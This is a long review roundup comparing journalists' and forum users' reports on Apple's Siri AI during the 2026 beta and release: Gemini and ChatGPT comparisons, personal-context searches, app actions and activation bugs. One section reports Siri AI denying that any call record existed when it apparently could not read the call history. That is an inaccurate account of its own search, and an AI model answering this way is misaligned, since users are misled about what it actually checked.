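Pixel Envy judged Siri AI better than any Siri Apple had released, and almost as good as the 2010 demonstration. The test's main weakness is the eight-year gap, since the writer did not rerun the whole set on iOS 26. The writer says Siri had changed little in the meantime, so a newer baseline might not have changed the result much.

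### Recent requests and past records

Techlicious had less success with questions about the past. The reviewer asked when a contact had last called, and Siri AI replied that there was no record of the contact ever calling, although the contact had called a handful of times in the previous weeks and months. The reviewer also asked for completed reminders about calling an accountant. There were several, but Siri AI found none.

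The reviewer concluded from this that Siri AI was much better at handling immediate requests than at finding information from a user's past. The personal memory that Apple had repeatedly promoted existed in theory but was still limited.

The pattern fits the reviewer's own results, but the age of the records may not be the cause. Some of the missing calls were only weeks old. Siri AI may have been unable to read any call history, even from that morning. It may also have searched only for unfinished reminders.

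*We Tried The New Siri Beta* (Wirth, 2026), published on the technology site SlashGear, reported much better results with old information. Siri AI found when Wirth had sold a device online and for how much. It estimated when Wirth had bought a keyboard by recognising the model in photos. When asked whether Wirth had visited the place that inspired the film *Spirited Away*, it showed pictures from a trip to Taiwan. It also identified Wirth's Japanese homework by translating a conversation with a tutor.

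These requests were harder than finding a phone call, because Siri AI had to interpret a conversation or recognise an object. Yet it could sometimes find old information in conversations and photos. It may have had more trouble with the call history and completed reminders because of where the phone kept them. But that doesn't explain every failure, since the newsletter that ChatGPT Work found for Viticci and Siri AI missed was an ordinary email.

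An unfinished index is an unlikely explanation. Wirth waited until both test devices had finished indexing, and *Siri AI Hands On* reports that one phone took a little over a week to finish. In a companion article about the public beta, Techlicious says its reviewer had been running the beta since the first day, five weeks earlier.

### Whether Siri AI made things up

The Techlicious reviewer wrote that they had not caught Siri AI making anything up "even once", and that it said so when it didn't know something or couldn't find it. The answer about the phone calls seems inconsistent with that.

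The missing reminders are the less serious error. Techlicious says only that Siri AI came back with nothing. If Siri AI reported finding no matching reminders, it described a failed search accurately. With the calls, it said that no record existed. If it couldn't read the call history, as the reviewer supposed, it had no basis for that claim and should have said that it couldn't check.

The reviewer's claim therefore holds only in a narrow sense. Siri AI did not invent a call or a reminder, but its denial was the same kind of error as the one about Moren's neighbour. The payment was a different kind of error, since the reviewer had asked for the latest payment and Siri AI gave a real but earlier one.

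The reviewer trusted Siri AI more after seeing how it responded to the correction about the payment. That is reasonable up to a point, but users can correct only the errors they notice, and correcting Siri AI had not helped Viticci with his overdue tasks.

### The advice to wait

In its companion article, Techlicious recommended that most people wait for the finished version in the autumn. The reviewer thought Siri was "finally good", so the advice was more about the rest of iOS 27.

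Some app icons had vanished from the reviewer's iPhone 17 Pro, and the camera was sometimes much slower. Battery life suffered most, and the reviewer suspected the cause was Apple Intelligence features such as notification summaries, which had been off on the same phone under iOS 26. Going back to iOS 26 required connecting the phone to a computer and setting it up again. Techlicious would give the same advice about any beta, but saw no problem with enthusiasts trying this one, especially on a spare phone.

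The article's one new complaint is that Siri AI failed to pull up the reviewer's email because the reviewer used the Gmail app. Smith had the same problem.

Techlicious also described Siri AI as roughly on par with what Google had offered for a while. This is a general impression, as the reviewer does not report testing Gemini.

### Forty-eight hours against Gemini

The best early comparison with Gemini is Android Authority's *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini* (2026), published about a week after Apple announced Siri AI. The reviewer ran the first developer beta on an iPhone 17 Pro and gave both assistants the same practical tasks at the same time.

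The first task was to find a restaurant that an acquaintance had recommended in a text message, check whether it would be open at the weekend and arrange lunch there. Siri AI found the message, looked up the opening hours and, after a follow-up request, drafted an email and scheduled the lunch. Gemini could not find the message, although the reviewer had given it access to Messages. It also failed several times to find a test invitation in the reviewer's email. It got the opening hours right, but wrote a reply as text in the chat instead of an email ready to send. The whole exchange took about five minutes.

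Next, the reviewer asked both assistants to plan the day using the information they had. Siri AI found an email listing overdue tasks in Asana, a project management service, and suggested finishing them. It also suggested going out for lunch, since it was nearly lunchtime, and replying to an invitation to a watch collectors' meeting. Gemini found nothing in the inbox.

Siri AI clearly did better on both tasks, but Gemini's failures may have had a single cause. Gemini repeatedly found nothing in Gmail, which is Google's own service, so its connection to the account may have been faulty. The reviewer doesn't describe checking this. It is also unclear whether the text message was on both phones. If it was only on the iPhone, Gemini could not have found it.

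The two assistants performed about equally when the reviewer asked what was on the screen, a long email thread with a picture of a ticket. Both summarised it and could create calendar entries from it. They also kept up when the reviewer changed a request mid-sentence or jumped from the weather to historical trivia. The reviewer preferred Siri AI's shorter answers and its voice, though the voice sounded less impressive on an iPad Air that could not run Apple's larger on-device model.

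Gemini did better on the two creative tasks. The reviewer asked both assistants for an article about the virtual band Gorillaz in the reviewer's own style. Siri AI's version was decent but too clinical. Gemini's came closer, though neither sounded much like the reviewer, who called it a tie with a slight edge to Gemini. The reviewer thought Gemini had an unfair advantage because it could learn from years of writing in Gmail and Google Drive. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier tasks, in which Gemini found nothing in the reviewer's inbox.

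The difference was larger with images. Given a photograph of the reviewer and the prompt "Make me look like I'm in Tokyo", Apple's software put the reviewer in front of an office block, and the likeness was inconsistent. Gemini's picture was much better.

The last test was continuing a conversation on another device. A travel conversation started with Siri on the iPhone appeared on the iPad after a short wait. Gemini's conversation appeared within seconds in a web browser on a MacBook, and would have been available on a Windows computer too. The reviewer did not declare a winner because the better choice depends on which devices someone owns.

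Android Authority was most impressed by Siri AI's use of personal information, where Techlicious later found its worst faults. The lunch and the watch meeting were current plans, so these results fit Techlicious's view that Siri AI worked best with current information. The June test did not include questions about records from months earlier.

### Ten questions for both assistants

Stuff's *I asked Apple’s new Siri AI and Google Gemini*, published on 19 June, includes every question and answer in full, which makes it the easiest of the comparisons to check. Editor-in-chief Dan Grabham asked ChatGPT to suggest questions that would test an AI's reasoning, memory, honesty and creativity, then edited them.

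Both assistants solved the four puzzles about sheep, a bat and ball, machines and trains. They also recognised that nobody had yet won the 2034 World Cup. Several of the puzzles are so well known that a model could have learned the answers from the web, so solving them is weak evidence of reasoning. The train problem is a somewhat better test because it requires a calculation, and both assistants correctly answered that the trains would meet at 11:13:20.

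Siri AI and Gemini differed more when Grabham said he was flying from London to Sydney the next day and asked about the weather. Gemini wouldn't give a forecast unless he specified whether he meant Sydney in Australia or in Nova Scotia. Siri AI assumed Australia, forecast drizzle and a high of 19°C, and added a note about the other Sydney. Grabham found this more useful, and most travellers probably would. But the forecast was for the day he was leaving, and flights from London normally land in Australia the day after.

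Grabham also missed an apparent error in the answers about the New York subway. Siri AI gave the fare as $2.90, while Gemini gave $3.00 and cited a transit authority notice about the new fare. He noted that Gemini had explained how to pay, but he didn't mention that the two fares differed.

Grabham judged Gemini and Siri AI to be close, with Gemini slightly better at reasoning and Siri AI briefer and more willing to make assumptions. None of his questions involved personal data or an action in an app, so he tested Siri AI only as a chatbot.

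Grabham later put the same ten questions to ChatGPT, in Stuff's *I asked Apple’s new Siri AI and ChatGPT the same 10 questions*. Siri AI's answers are identical to the June ones, down to the Sydney forecast, so he evidently reused them. ChatGPT first gave the wrong time for the trains to meet, 11:12, then calculated the correct one. It also gave the fare as $2.90, and Grabham described the two assistants' transport answers as very similar.

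### TechRadar's six weeks

In TechRadar's *I compared Siri AI to Gemini on Android*, published on 8 September 2026, Jason Cipriani describes using Siri AI on a MacBook Neo, an iPad Pro and an iPad Mini. During the first six weeks of the beta, he often gave Gemini the same prompts he gave Siri AI. That period ended around 20 July, so his experience covers much the same software as the July reviews despite the later date.

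Cipriani's article is an opinion piece about which assistant was more pleasant to use day to day. He does not quote any of the prompts or answers, or say how often either assistant was right. With Siri, he never had to choose a model and always dealt with one consistent assistant, and he concluded from this that Apple understood what most people want from AI.

He has a point about convenience, since someone who wants to know when a shop closes has no reason to care whether a small or a large model answers. But the same design left Viticci with no idea what to do when a request failed. The Techlicious reviewer wanted more choice and was waiting for a promised option to use Claude for Siri's harder questions, since the July beta offered only ChatGPT.

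Cipriani bases his claim about "most people" on his own preference. In 2011 he used Siri so much that his family called it his girlfriend, but he then lost interest, and the same thing happened each time Apple added new features. Six weeks is a better trial than 48 hours, but it may still be too short to tell whether the habit will last.

None of his three Apple devices was an iPhone, so his article provides little evidence about Siri AI as a phone assistant, which is how most other reviewers used it.

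### Tasks in other companies' apps

In June, Gemini was clearly ahead in third-party apps. Tom's Guide reported that it prepared the DoorDash order that Siri AI could not. Siri AI did better in a comparison from India after the release of iOS 27. In *Siri AI beats Gemini at the thing that matters most*, Singh (2026) used Siri AI on an iPhone alongside Gemini on a Google Pixel.

Singh asked Gemini to add a task to TickTick, a to-do app, but Gemini put it in Google Tasks without checking first. Siri AI could read out the day's tasks in TickTick, add new ones and manage them without Singh having to name the app each time. It could also add groceries to a cart in Blinkit, an Indian delivery app, which Singh used several times a week.

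Singh's experience is consistent with Velasco's, because the two assistants supported different apps in different countries. Gemini worked with the grocery service Instacart and the property site Zillow in North America, but Singh used almost none of the services it supported. Apple's team in India had worked closely with local developers. So an American who orders through DoorDash and an Indian who orders through Blinkit could reach opposite conclusions about which assistant is more capable.

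The Blinkit result also shows that Siri AI could fill a shopping cart in at least one third-party app by October. Apple did not announce its wider developer tools until November, so some companies evidently did not need to wait for them.

### How well controlled the comparisons were

A comparison counts as controlled here if both assistants got the same prompt on the same day. Only Android Authority's comparison clearly met that standard, though Stuff's first test probably did too.

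| Comparison | Siri AI against | Same prompts? | Same day? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android Authority, June | Gemini | Yes | Yes, side by side | Controlled |
| Stuff, June | Gemini | Yes, all printed | Not stated | Probably controlled |
| Stuff, July | ChatGPT | Yes, all printed | No, Siri AI's answers reused | Partly controlled |
| Pixel Envy, June | Siri in 2018 | Yes, apart from a film title | No, eight years apart | Partly controlled |
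| Techlicious, July | Old Siri | Not shown | Not shown | Impression |
| TechRadar, September | Gemini | Often, none quoted | Not stated | Impression |
| Singh, October | Gemini | Adding a task to TickTick | Not stated | Mostly impression |

Even in the controlled tests, identical wording doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Unlike a question about public facts, a question about someone's messages depends on what is stored on each phone and which accounts the owner has connected. To compare the assistants fairly, a tester would need to put the same messages and emails on both phones and confirm that each assistant could reach them, which none of these reviewers describes doing.

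Some articles with "vs" in the headline involved no testing of Siri AI. *Apple's Siri AI vs Google's Gemini* (Gonzales, 2026), published six days before the public beta, compared Apple's announced features with what Gemini could already do. Gonzales said so openly but still named a winner in each category. Siri AI won for device control, partly because it was supposed to make adjusting settings easier. But Smith's requests about settings failed, and Techlicious named controlling the phone as the area where Siri AI stumbled.

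## Shorter tests of everyday use

Several shorter reviews from June to early August describe only a few requests, so they add little evidence about how often Siri AI worked. But most of the reviewers make clear what they wanted from an assistant, which helps explain why people using much the same software disagreed about it.

### The Siri that Apple had promised

For a SlashGear review published on 30 June, Jordan Wirth tested whether Apple had finally built the Siri it demonstrated at WWDC 2024. Wirth ran the developer beta on an iPhone and an iPad and asked complex, unusual questions modelled on Apple's demonstrations from 2024 and 2026. The testing lasted less than three weeks because Wirth first had to wait for access from the waiting list and for indexing.

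Wirth concluded that Siri AI was "effectively on par with the original 2024 demo". The answers about the Japanese homework and the device sold online support this, at least for personal context. But Wirth also found many misunderstandings, bugs and irrelevant answers, and wrote the review assuming Apple would fix most or all of them by September.

The verdict is therefore partly a forecast. A demonstration is also an easy standard to meet in one respect, because it shows only successes. An assistant that gave nonsensical answers to a third of questions could still reproduce everything Apple showed on stage, given a few attempts.

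Cult of Mac ran a similar test earlier in June, on the first developer beta. Its reviewer installed the beta on their main iPhone and had Siri AI as their only voice assistant for a week. They repeated the three biggest demonstrations from Apple's keynote, replacing Apple's questions with ones about their own life. In nearly all the tests, Siri AI performed as well as it had for Apple.

This is useful evidence because the reviewer's phone held ordinary messages and mail, so the features worked on data Apple had not chosen. But their success may still have depended on the tasks, since Apple had good reason to show requests that Siri AI handled well. Repeating those requests would not have uncovered the trouble Smith had with phone settings.

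José Adorno also had the 2024 promises in mind in BGR's *5 Siri AI Features That Will Change How You Use Your iPhone*, published the day after the public beta came out. He had spent a month using Siri AI to work with his personal information, do on-screen tasks and create shortcuts. He thought Apple was delivering what users expected from the assistant and "even a bit more".

### Joanna Stern's week

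Joanna Stern, a technology journalist formerly at The Wall Street Journal, made a video about her first week with Siri AI in June. She firmly concluded that Siri was finally good, according to 9to5Mac's *Joanna Stern spent one week with new Siri AI*.

On a trip to the beach, she asked Siri AI what souvenirs to buy for her children, based on what it knew about them. She called the reply "pretty dead-on" and asked how it knew so much. The information had come from the Messages app.

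The request resembles Wong's question about his girlfriend's favourite foods, but after working out what the children liked, Siri AI also had to suggest something a beach shop might sell. Many souvenirs would have seemed like good answers, whereas Moren's test had only one correct answer, the return date the neighbour had given.

In another example, Siri AI used Stern's calendar, messages and voicemail to suggest what she could work on that day. But the Techlicious reviewer later got a response from Siri AI that there was no record of a contact ever calling. If both results are typical, Siri AI could use voicemail but not the call history.

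Stern said that AI is only as good as its data, and that Apple has a lot of hers. She was even considering switching to Apple Mail. Smith had hoped that Apple would improve support for Gmail, but switching would work sooner. It would also make Stern more dependent on Apple, since she would lose more by moving to another phone if she kept more of her information in Apple's apps.

Stern also showed mistakes Siri AI still made and tested how it handled tasks the old Siri did well. She asked it for medical advice and made romantic advances to see what limits Apple had set. 9to5Mac mentions these tests without giving their results, so its summary probably makes her week sound smoother than it was.

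David Sparks, who writes MacSparky, said her verdict matched his own. He said the version she had reviewed would be "just the floor" if outside developers supported it.

### A casual user's three wishes

Ryan Christoffel, who wrote 9to5Mac's summary of Stern's video, published his own opinion on 23 July after more than a month with the beta. He calls himself a "casual" AI user. He doesn't build apps with AI or compare models, and mostly uses it in place of a search engine. Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*, judged Siri AI by the three upgrades he had wanted most:

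- knowledge of the world in general
- a conversational interface
- the same Siri on all of Apple's devices

He was satisfied with all three, but he doesn't describe any individual requests.

The old Siri could answer questions only in the subject areas Apple had built into it. Christoffel found that Siri AI could answer questions about almost anything, and Wong and Moren's successful questions about sport, films and curtain rods support this. He also liked asking follow-up questions and returning to earlier conversations in the Siri app. But ChatGPT had offered both general knowledge and conversation for years, so Siri AI could meet these two wishes just by becoming an ordinary chatbot.

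Christoffel has the least evidence for his third wish. The old Siri could do different things on different devices. He writes that Apple designed Siri AI to be the same on the iPhone, iPad, Mac and Apple Watch, and that the Apple TV and the HomePod, Apple's smart speaker, should soon follow.

This describes Apple's plan better than it describes the betas. Apple left Siri AI out of the first watch beta, and Android Authority's reviewer found the voice less impressive on an iPad Air. In July, someone with a new iPhone and a HomePod would still have had two different versions of Siri, and the HomePod's probably lacked the iPhone version's ability to work out what "those" referred to.

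Christoffel guesses that he is much like the average iPhone user. He may be right about how most people use AI, but he writes for an Apple news site, and many iPhone owners keep their mail and plans in other companies' apps, where Siri AI was weakest. His conclusion is milder than his headline. He writes that, from early signs, the new Siri "could prove worth the wait" for the average iPhone user.

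The tester in Digital Trends' *3 siri ai features that have genuinely improved my day to day* also valued simple improvements most. The article seems to describe the finished version of iOS 27. The first feature was Spotlight, the search box that opens with a swipe down the screen. The tester had long used it to find apps, do calculations and search the web, and now found it much faster and better, so an owner could benefit without learning anything new about Siri.

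### Knowing which actions exist

Benjamin Mayo wanted Siri AI to do things for him as well as answer questions. In *The New Siri AI*, published by early August, he called it strong on general knowledge, solid on personal questions and competent at actions, "as long as you know what actions it can perform". He doesn't say which phone he used or how long he tested it.

Mayo's condition follows from App Intents. He writes that Siri AI can usually find and run an action if an app has declared it, and can't help if the app hasn't. He adds that this also applies to Apple's own apps and the system settings. Wong's request to see his free storage is a likely example, since it involved only Apple's software.

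In Mayo's best example, he is looking at a place in Maps that he wants to visit and tells Siri AI to add it to his calendar for the weekend. Without further help, Siri AI reads the place from the screen, works out the date and runs an action that creates a calendar event, so it doesn't have to press any buttons in Maps.

He used to find these entries too laborious to make by hand, because he had to fill in the details of the place and several other fields. Now he uses Calendar and Reminders more than ever. A comparison of speeds would miss this benefit, because Siri AI got him to make entries he had not bothered to make before.

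Apple gives a similar example of on-screen awareness. Someone receives a text about a potluck, discusses with Siri AI what to bring, and then has it add a recipe to the Notes app. Again, Siri AI reads one app and uses a declared action in another.

Mayo explains that Siri AI can take a snapshot of the screen but cannot operate the interface. When it has no action for a task, the snapshot may show the button the user wants to press, but Siri AI still can't press it. He writes that it then says it can't do the task, and can often list the steps for doing it by hand.

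Claude and Codex don't have this limit on a Mac. Mayo says they readily move the mouse and run commands until the job is done, so they can use the screen or the command line when an action is missing. He thinks people who already use such agents will find Siri AI a bit lacklustre.

Controlling the screen has drawbacks that Mayo doesn't discuss. An agent that can press any button can press the wrong one, and working through an app's screens is slow, as Velasco's coffee order showed. A declared action is faster and limits what can go wrong. A sensible design might use declared actions where they exist and the screen where they don't, and ask the owner to confirm anything that costs money or can't be undone.

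Mayo could imagine Apple moving in this direction. Rajesh Pandey (2026), in *Apple wants to turn Siri into your personal AI agent*, reported on 20 November that new job listings revealed plans for an agent that completes complex tasks for its owner, like Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Hiring is an early step, however, and Apple could build such an agent by chaining declared actions, without letting it operate the screen.

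Until then, owners face the problem in Mayo's condition. Siri AI understands almost any wording, which makes it harder to tell what it can't do. Many owners would never think to ask it to delete a group of browser tabs or add a photo to a board in Freeform, Apple's whiteboard app. Both are among the Apple examples that Cult of Mac reproduces.

Owners could try a request and see what happens. A failed request wastes little time if Siri AI clearly says it can't help and then lists the steps, as Mayo describes. Wong learned its limits this way, though it took him about two weeks.

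But trial and error works only if the replies are accurate, and often they weren't. Smith's settings requests failed without explanation, and Siri AI asked Viticci to confirm a request before refusing it. When Siri AI didn't rotate Wong's photo, he could reasonably have concluded that it had no rotation action, though Apple lists one. An owner who gets one refusal can't tell whether to give up for good or try again after the next update.

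A list of working requests would solve part of the problem by showing people what is possible. In September, *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026) directed readers to a test in which David Pogue tried 125 requests. But few owners will study a list before asking their phone for something, and the available actions change whenever a developer updates an app.

Mayo's other complaint was that dictation still lagged behind. Siri AI usually understood him even when it transcribed some words wrongly. Smith had praised the new dictation, but their phones may have had different versions of it.

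### How their wishes shaped their verdicts

Mayo's ranking of Siri AI's abilities roughly matches how satisfied these reviewers were. Christoffel, who reports no failures, mainly wanted answers to general questions, which Mayo considered Siri AI's greatest strength. Wirth and Stern concentrated on personal information and were very positive, though both found mistakes. Mayo also wanted Siri AI to perform actions, and his main criticism is that some were missing. Viticci, who wanted long chains of actions, was the least satisfied.

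The Siri app shows especially clearly how opinions depended on what each reviewer wanted, because all three were judging the same feature. Christoffel wanted somewhere to keep his conversations and found the app convenient, while Moren and Viticci were disappointed because they wanted better ways to organise theirs. Some of Viticci's complaints were about bugs, but the lack of folders would have bothered Christoffel only if he had wanted them.

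What people asked for also affected how much they checked the results. Someone who asks a trivia question usually doesn't know the answer and has little reason to look it up, so a wrong answer can easily go unnoticed. Even Stuff's editor, who was testing two assistants, didn't notice that they gave different subway fares. But someone who asks Siri AI to rotate a photo sees immediately when it hasn't. Casual users may report fewer errors partly because they ask for things where errors are harder to notice.

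Christoffel's satisfaction is therefore better evidence that Siri AI is pleasant to use than that its answers are correct. Mayo comes closest to separating the two. He calls Siri AI's general knowledge "good enough" for the trivia he asks about, and he doesn't mind that "nothing it does is cutting-edge". A reviewer who needed it to finish a long job could accept all his facts and still reach the opposite verdict.

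## Which of the July faults remained when iOS 27 was released

Apple released iOS 27 to the public on 14 September 2026, two months after the first public beta, and announced the arrival of Siri AI in its newsroom the same day.

Two of the July complaints clearly still applied. Siri AI worked with only certain kinds of third-party apps, and the Siri app was still very basic. The errors and failed searches were intermittent even in July, so a reviewer who didn't run into them in September couldn't be sure that Apple had fixed them.

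### What Apple released, and where

Siri AI kept its beta label. According to iPhone in Canada's *Apple Confirms iOS 27 Release Date* (2026), Apple said at its iPhone event on 9 September that the assistant would launch as a beta in English, with French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish to follow in October. MacStories reports that the five languages arrived in iOS 27.2, also as a beta.

| Version | Date | What changed for Siri AI |
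|---|---|---|
| iOS 27 | 14 September 2026 | Public release in English |
| iOS 27.2 | 26 October 2026 | More kinds of data to search, memory of earlier conversations, five more languages |
| iOS 27.3 developer beta | 3 November 2026 | Developers can test their own actions |
| iOS 27.3 | Probably January 2027 | iCloud+ subscribers can get a higher daily limit |

The new languages did little for people in Paris, Lisbon or Madrid, because Apple still withheld Siri AI from iPhones in the European Union. Apple gives its side of the dispute in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), which says that EU regulators accepted none of its proposals for introducing Siri AI while safely supporting other companies' assistants.

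On its Irish website, Apple also excludes the Apple Watch, which settles the contradiction between its June releases. The restriction was still in force in October, when MacStories reported that Apple would not sell its new home display, HomeView, in the EU because Siri AI wasn't available there.

Apple's public release notes are little help in tracing individual faults. The copy in iClarified's *iOS 27 Release Notes* (2026) describes Siri AI as more intelligent, knowledgeable and capable, which could be true even if a particular bug remained. Apple lists known issues in separate notes for developers. Reviews and users' reports are better evidence of what happened on people's phones.

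### Unexplained errors

Viticci had suspected that Apple's larger server model was behind the frequent reply "Uh oh, something went wrong" in July.

Some testers had a worse version of the problem. In *Siri AI broken*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one user reported getting the same message every time they asked when the next Friday the 13th was. Other simple questions also failed, and neither restarting the phone nor checking the network helped. A second user said they had seen the problem since the first beta.

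The date question needs no private data and very little reasoning, so trouble with the large model probably doesn't explain the error, unless Siri AI was sending simple questions to that model. This user also got the error every time, whereas Viticci could sometimes get an answer by asking again. That suggests a fault in the set-up of the user's phone or account, and the same message may have appeared for several different problems.

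An Apple engineer asked whether the error still occurred in beta 4 and then asked for a bug report. A user filed one and later asked for news. The engineer replied that Apple can't discuss individual reports on the forum, so others with the same error could not learn from the thread whether Apple had found the cause.

Tsai (2026) collected several reviewers' opinions of the released version in *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)*. One of them, Viticci, wrote that "by and large, what Apple has built works". This is much kinder than his July judgement, though he still calls the results "hit or miss" in the introduction to the same review.

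Andrew Cunningham of Ars Technica, whom Tsai also quotes, found that most Siri requests on a Mac failed when he turned off the internet connection. He concluded that the Mac's own models could do little by themselves and that Siri mainly used AFM 3 Cloud, Apple's everyday server model. If iPhones work the same way, a weak signal could still cause a failure that looks like a fault in Siri AI. It is unclear whether the finished version explains such failures any better than the July betas did.

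Apple has promised to notify users in one case, when they reach the daily limit and advanced requests pause. In Apple's examples, quoted by MacStories, texting Mark a party address that the user dictates is an everyday request, while having Siri AI find the address and tell Mark when to leave is an advanced one. So the limit will affect the requests that most clearly distinguish Siri AI from the old Siri.

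### Testers who could not turn Siri AI on

The July reviews probably made the beta look smoother than it was, because only people whose phones had activated Siri AI could review it. Posts on Apple's developer forum describe some of the problems the reviews left out.

The most detailed report is *iOS 27 beta 3/4*, from the owner of an iPhone 15 Pro, one of the oldest phones that can run Siri AI. The phone never enrolled in Siri AI on either beta. Its log recorded hundreds of checks for access, and each ended immediately without an attempt to enrol.

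The tester reset the phone's settings, tried several networks, and created a new Apple account with the region set to the United States, but none of this worked. With the region set to Ukraine, where Siri AI wasn't available, the old Siri answered normally. With the American account and region, the phone responded to "Hey Siri" and then hung, so the tester could use neither the old assistant nor the new one. Like Viticci's access in Italy, this difference suggests that Apple was using account or region settings to decide who could use Siri AI.

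Apple Support told the tester that the release of iOS 27 would solve the problem, but Siri AI still didn't activate on 15 September, the day after the release. The storage used by Apple Intelligence had grown from 3.38 to 6.78 GB, which the tester took as proof that the download was complete and only the enrolment step was broken.

That conclusion is slightly overstated, because the beta had at one point offered a download of about 9.5 GB. But an iPad Pro on the same account and network had activated Apple Intelligence, so the fault probably lay with the iPhone or with Apple's record of it.

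In *iOS 27 Beta 1*, owners of newer phones describe a different failure. Their phones came off the waiting list, offered the new Siri and changed the label in Settings to "Siri (Beta)". But the old Siri still appeared when they called it, and it didn't work for the person who started the thread. Some users managed to open the hidden Siri app through Safari, where they read that an update was in progress.

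One of them solved the problem by going back to iOS 26 and setting up the phone as new. Restoring the phone from a backup had not worked, so something in the saved data or settings may have caused the problem. Another user turned Siri off, changed its language from British to American English, restarted the phone and turned Siri back on. Opening the Siri app then triggered an update that fixed the problem.

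Not everyone thought one feature was worth erasing a working phone for, and one contributor advised waiting for the next update. Waiting didn't help everyone either, since one user still had the fault in beta 8, which they had heard would be the last beta before the release. The owner of the iPhone 15 Pro doesn't mention erasing the phone and setting it up as new, so it is unknown whether that would have worked on that phone too.

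In *Siri ai not working*, Chdy had also come off the waiting list but could not use the assistant, and wanted an iPhone that worked entirely hands-free. An Apple engineer pointed to the known issues in the developer notes and said testers should expect some bugs in a beta.

These threads show that the faults existed and that at least one continued after the release. They can't show how common the faults were, because people go to a help forum when something has gone wrong. Apple had marked both of the iPhone 15 Pro owner's bug reports as having more than ten similar reports, but this doesn't give a failure rate, because the exact number of reports and the number of people who installed the betas are unknown.

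### Old messages and mail

In July, Viticci wrote that personal context had "literally never worked" in his examples. By September, his opinion had clearly improved, and he named personal context as one of three advantages that no other company could match, along with Siri AI's place in the operating system and its access to the apps people use every day. But an assistant can have unique access to someone's mail and still miss the right email, so his praise doesn't establish whether Siri AI could now find the newsletter it had missed in July.

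Other reviewers praised the finished version in more general terms. Moren (2026), in *iOS 27 Review*, called the system a marked improvement on its predecessor in design, performance and capabilities, though with room for further improvement. Ivan Mehta of TechCrunch, also in Tsai's collection, had used Siri for little beyond timers and alarms but now used it repeatedly for complex requests and questions about what was on the screen.

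Mehta's change of habit is good evidence that Siri AI had become useful to him. It is weaker evidence about whether Siri AI could find old messages, because it doesn't have to search for something that is already on the screen. Moren's general verdict doesn't show whether Siri AI would now give him his neighbour's return date.

The clearest progress came in October with iOS 27.2, which, according to MacStories, let Siri AI use voicemail, pictures attached to messages, and the names of people invited to calendar events. The update also improved results from browsing history and Reading List, where Safari keeps articles for later.

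These additions suggest that some searches may have failed because Siri AI had no access to the information people wanted. The released version didn't search pictures in Messages, for example, so if a friend had sent a photograph of a concert ticket, Siri AI could not have used it, however recent it was. Viticci and Techlicious had both suspected another cause, that Siri AI had trouble with older information.

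Voicemail is puzzling because Siri AI had apparently used Joanna Stern's in June. Apple may have removed that ability before the release and restored it later. MacStories does not mention call history among the new sources, so it is unclear whether Siri AI would still tell the Techlicious reviewer that a frequent caller had never called.

Wider access would not have prevented the error about Moren's neighbour, because Siri AI had already found that message.

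Shortly before the release, The New York Times reported that Siri AI still couldn't read Gmail. Apple's launch statement, which Tsai quotes, said Siri could already text a friend in WhatsApp and promised that users would "soon" be able to ask it to draft an email in Microsoft Outlook.

Both examples involve writing a message, but Smith had trouble finding one. An app's developer can let Siri AI create a draft without letting it search the inbox, so even if the Outlook promise is kept, Siri AI may still be unable to find an email about a parcel.

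### Actions in Apple's own apps and settings

Apple said at launch that Siri AI could take even more actions across the system. In one example, someone looking at a sports team's website asks it to find all the upcoming home games and add them to the calendar. Apple was describing what should work, and it is unclear whether Siri AI can now rotate Wong's photo, open the settings Smith asked for or get the songs from Viticci's playlist.

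In his September review, quoted by Tsai, Viticci said that Siri AI finally "clicked" because it could do things in apps that no outside agent could, although the actions were simpler and the results weren't always perfect.

In July, a writer at MacStories found that Siri AI chose the wrong screenshot and then couldn't pass it to Apple Frames. In the autumn, he took a screenshot and, in a single request, had Siri put the latest photo in a new note in Bear, a third-party note-taking app, with a title and a comment. This was better than anything he managed in July. It showed that Siri AI could pick out a recent picture and pass it to another app, at least when that app had a suitable action. Siri AI may still have been unable to run Apple Frames, which is a shortcut rather than an ordinary app action.

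The September release also lacked a feature that had worked in July. Velasco had praised the one-tap suggestions that turned a conversation into a calendar entry. Apple left the suggestions in Messages out of iOS 27 and restored them six weeks later in iOS 27.2.

Apple's plans for iOS 27.3 mostly concern other companies' apps. Letting DoorDash or a bank define new actions for Siri AI won't help someone check how much storage is free on the phone, because Apple has to supply that action itself.

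### Other companies' apps

At launch, Siri AI could understand free-form requests only in areas where Apple had prepared schemas. MacStories gives calendars, reminders and messages as examples. The developer who complained on Apple's forum that a hiking app fitted none of the categories had therefore found a real limit.

The one workaround was for an app to offer an App Shortcut, which responds to a set phrase containing the app's name. For example, users of The Outsiders, a fitness app, could get their training readiness or sleep data by asking for it "in The Outsiders". But users had to know what to say, which was one of the main inconveniences of the old Siri.

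Independent developers did a good deal within these limits. The apps that MacStories recommended during the autumn included:

- Haven, which stores the pairing codes for smart home devices and lets Siri fetch one by the device's name
- Structured, a day planner in which Siri AI can create and edit tasks
- Scrappy, which keeps notes, links and images that Siri AI can search and open
- Fin, a budgeting app whose transactions Siri can search and add to

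Most of these fit Apple's schemas well because they mainly involve finding, creating or changing an item. Ordering dinner requires more steps and choices. MacStories was also selecting its favourite new apps, so the list shows what a willing developer could do, but not how many apps on an ordinary phone worked with Siri AI.

With iOS 27.3, Apple is removing the restriction to particular kinds of app. Developers will be able to mark an existing App Intents action as a "tool", which Siri AI can then choose in response to an ordinary sentence. Each app can offer up to 40 tools. Apple told developers that schemas would remain the most reliable option where they exist, because it has already made sure they work.

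Requests that use the new tools go through Private Cloud Compute, so they need a connection and may count towards the daily limit. Developers also have to update their apps, and they can't submit the new tools to the App Store until spring 2027. For most iPhone owners in December 2026, the July complaint about missing apps therefore still applies, except to apps whose developers have already found a way to support Siri AI.

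### The Siri app

Viticci called the July version of the app "a bit of a mess", partly because of stuttering and letters that didn't appear. In a passage that Tsai quotes from Viticci's September review, he calls the app "extremely barebones" and compares it to chatbot design from two years earlier. This later criticism is about how little the app offers, so it doesn't show whether Apple had fixed the earlier bugs.

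Cunningham liked the same simplicity on the Mac. He had lost track of how many versions of Copilot Microsoft had shipped with Windows 11, and found a plain chronological list of his conversations a relief. His preference resembles Christoffel's in July, so the app's basic design and the disagreement about it both remained after the release.

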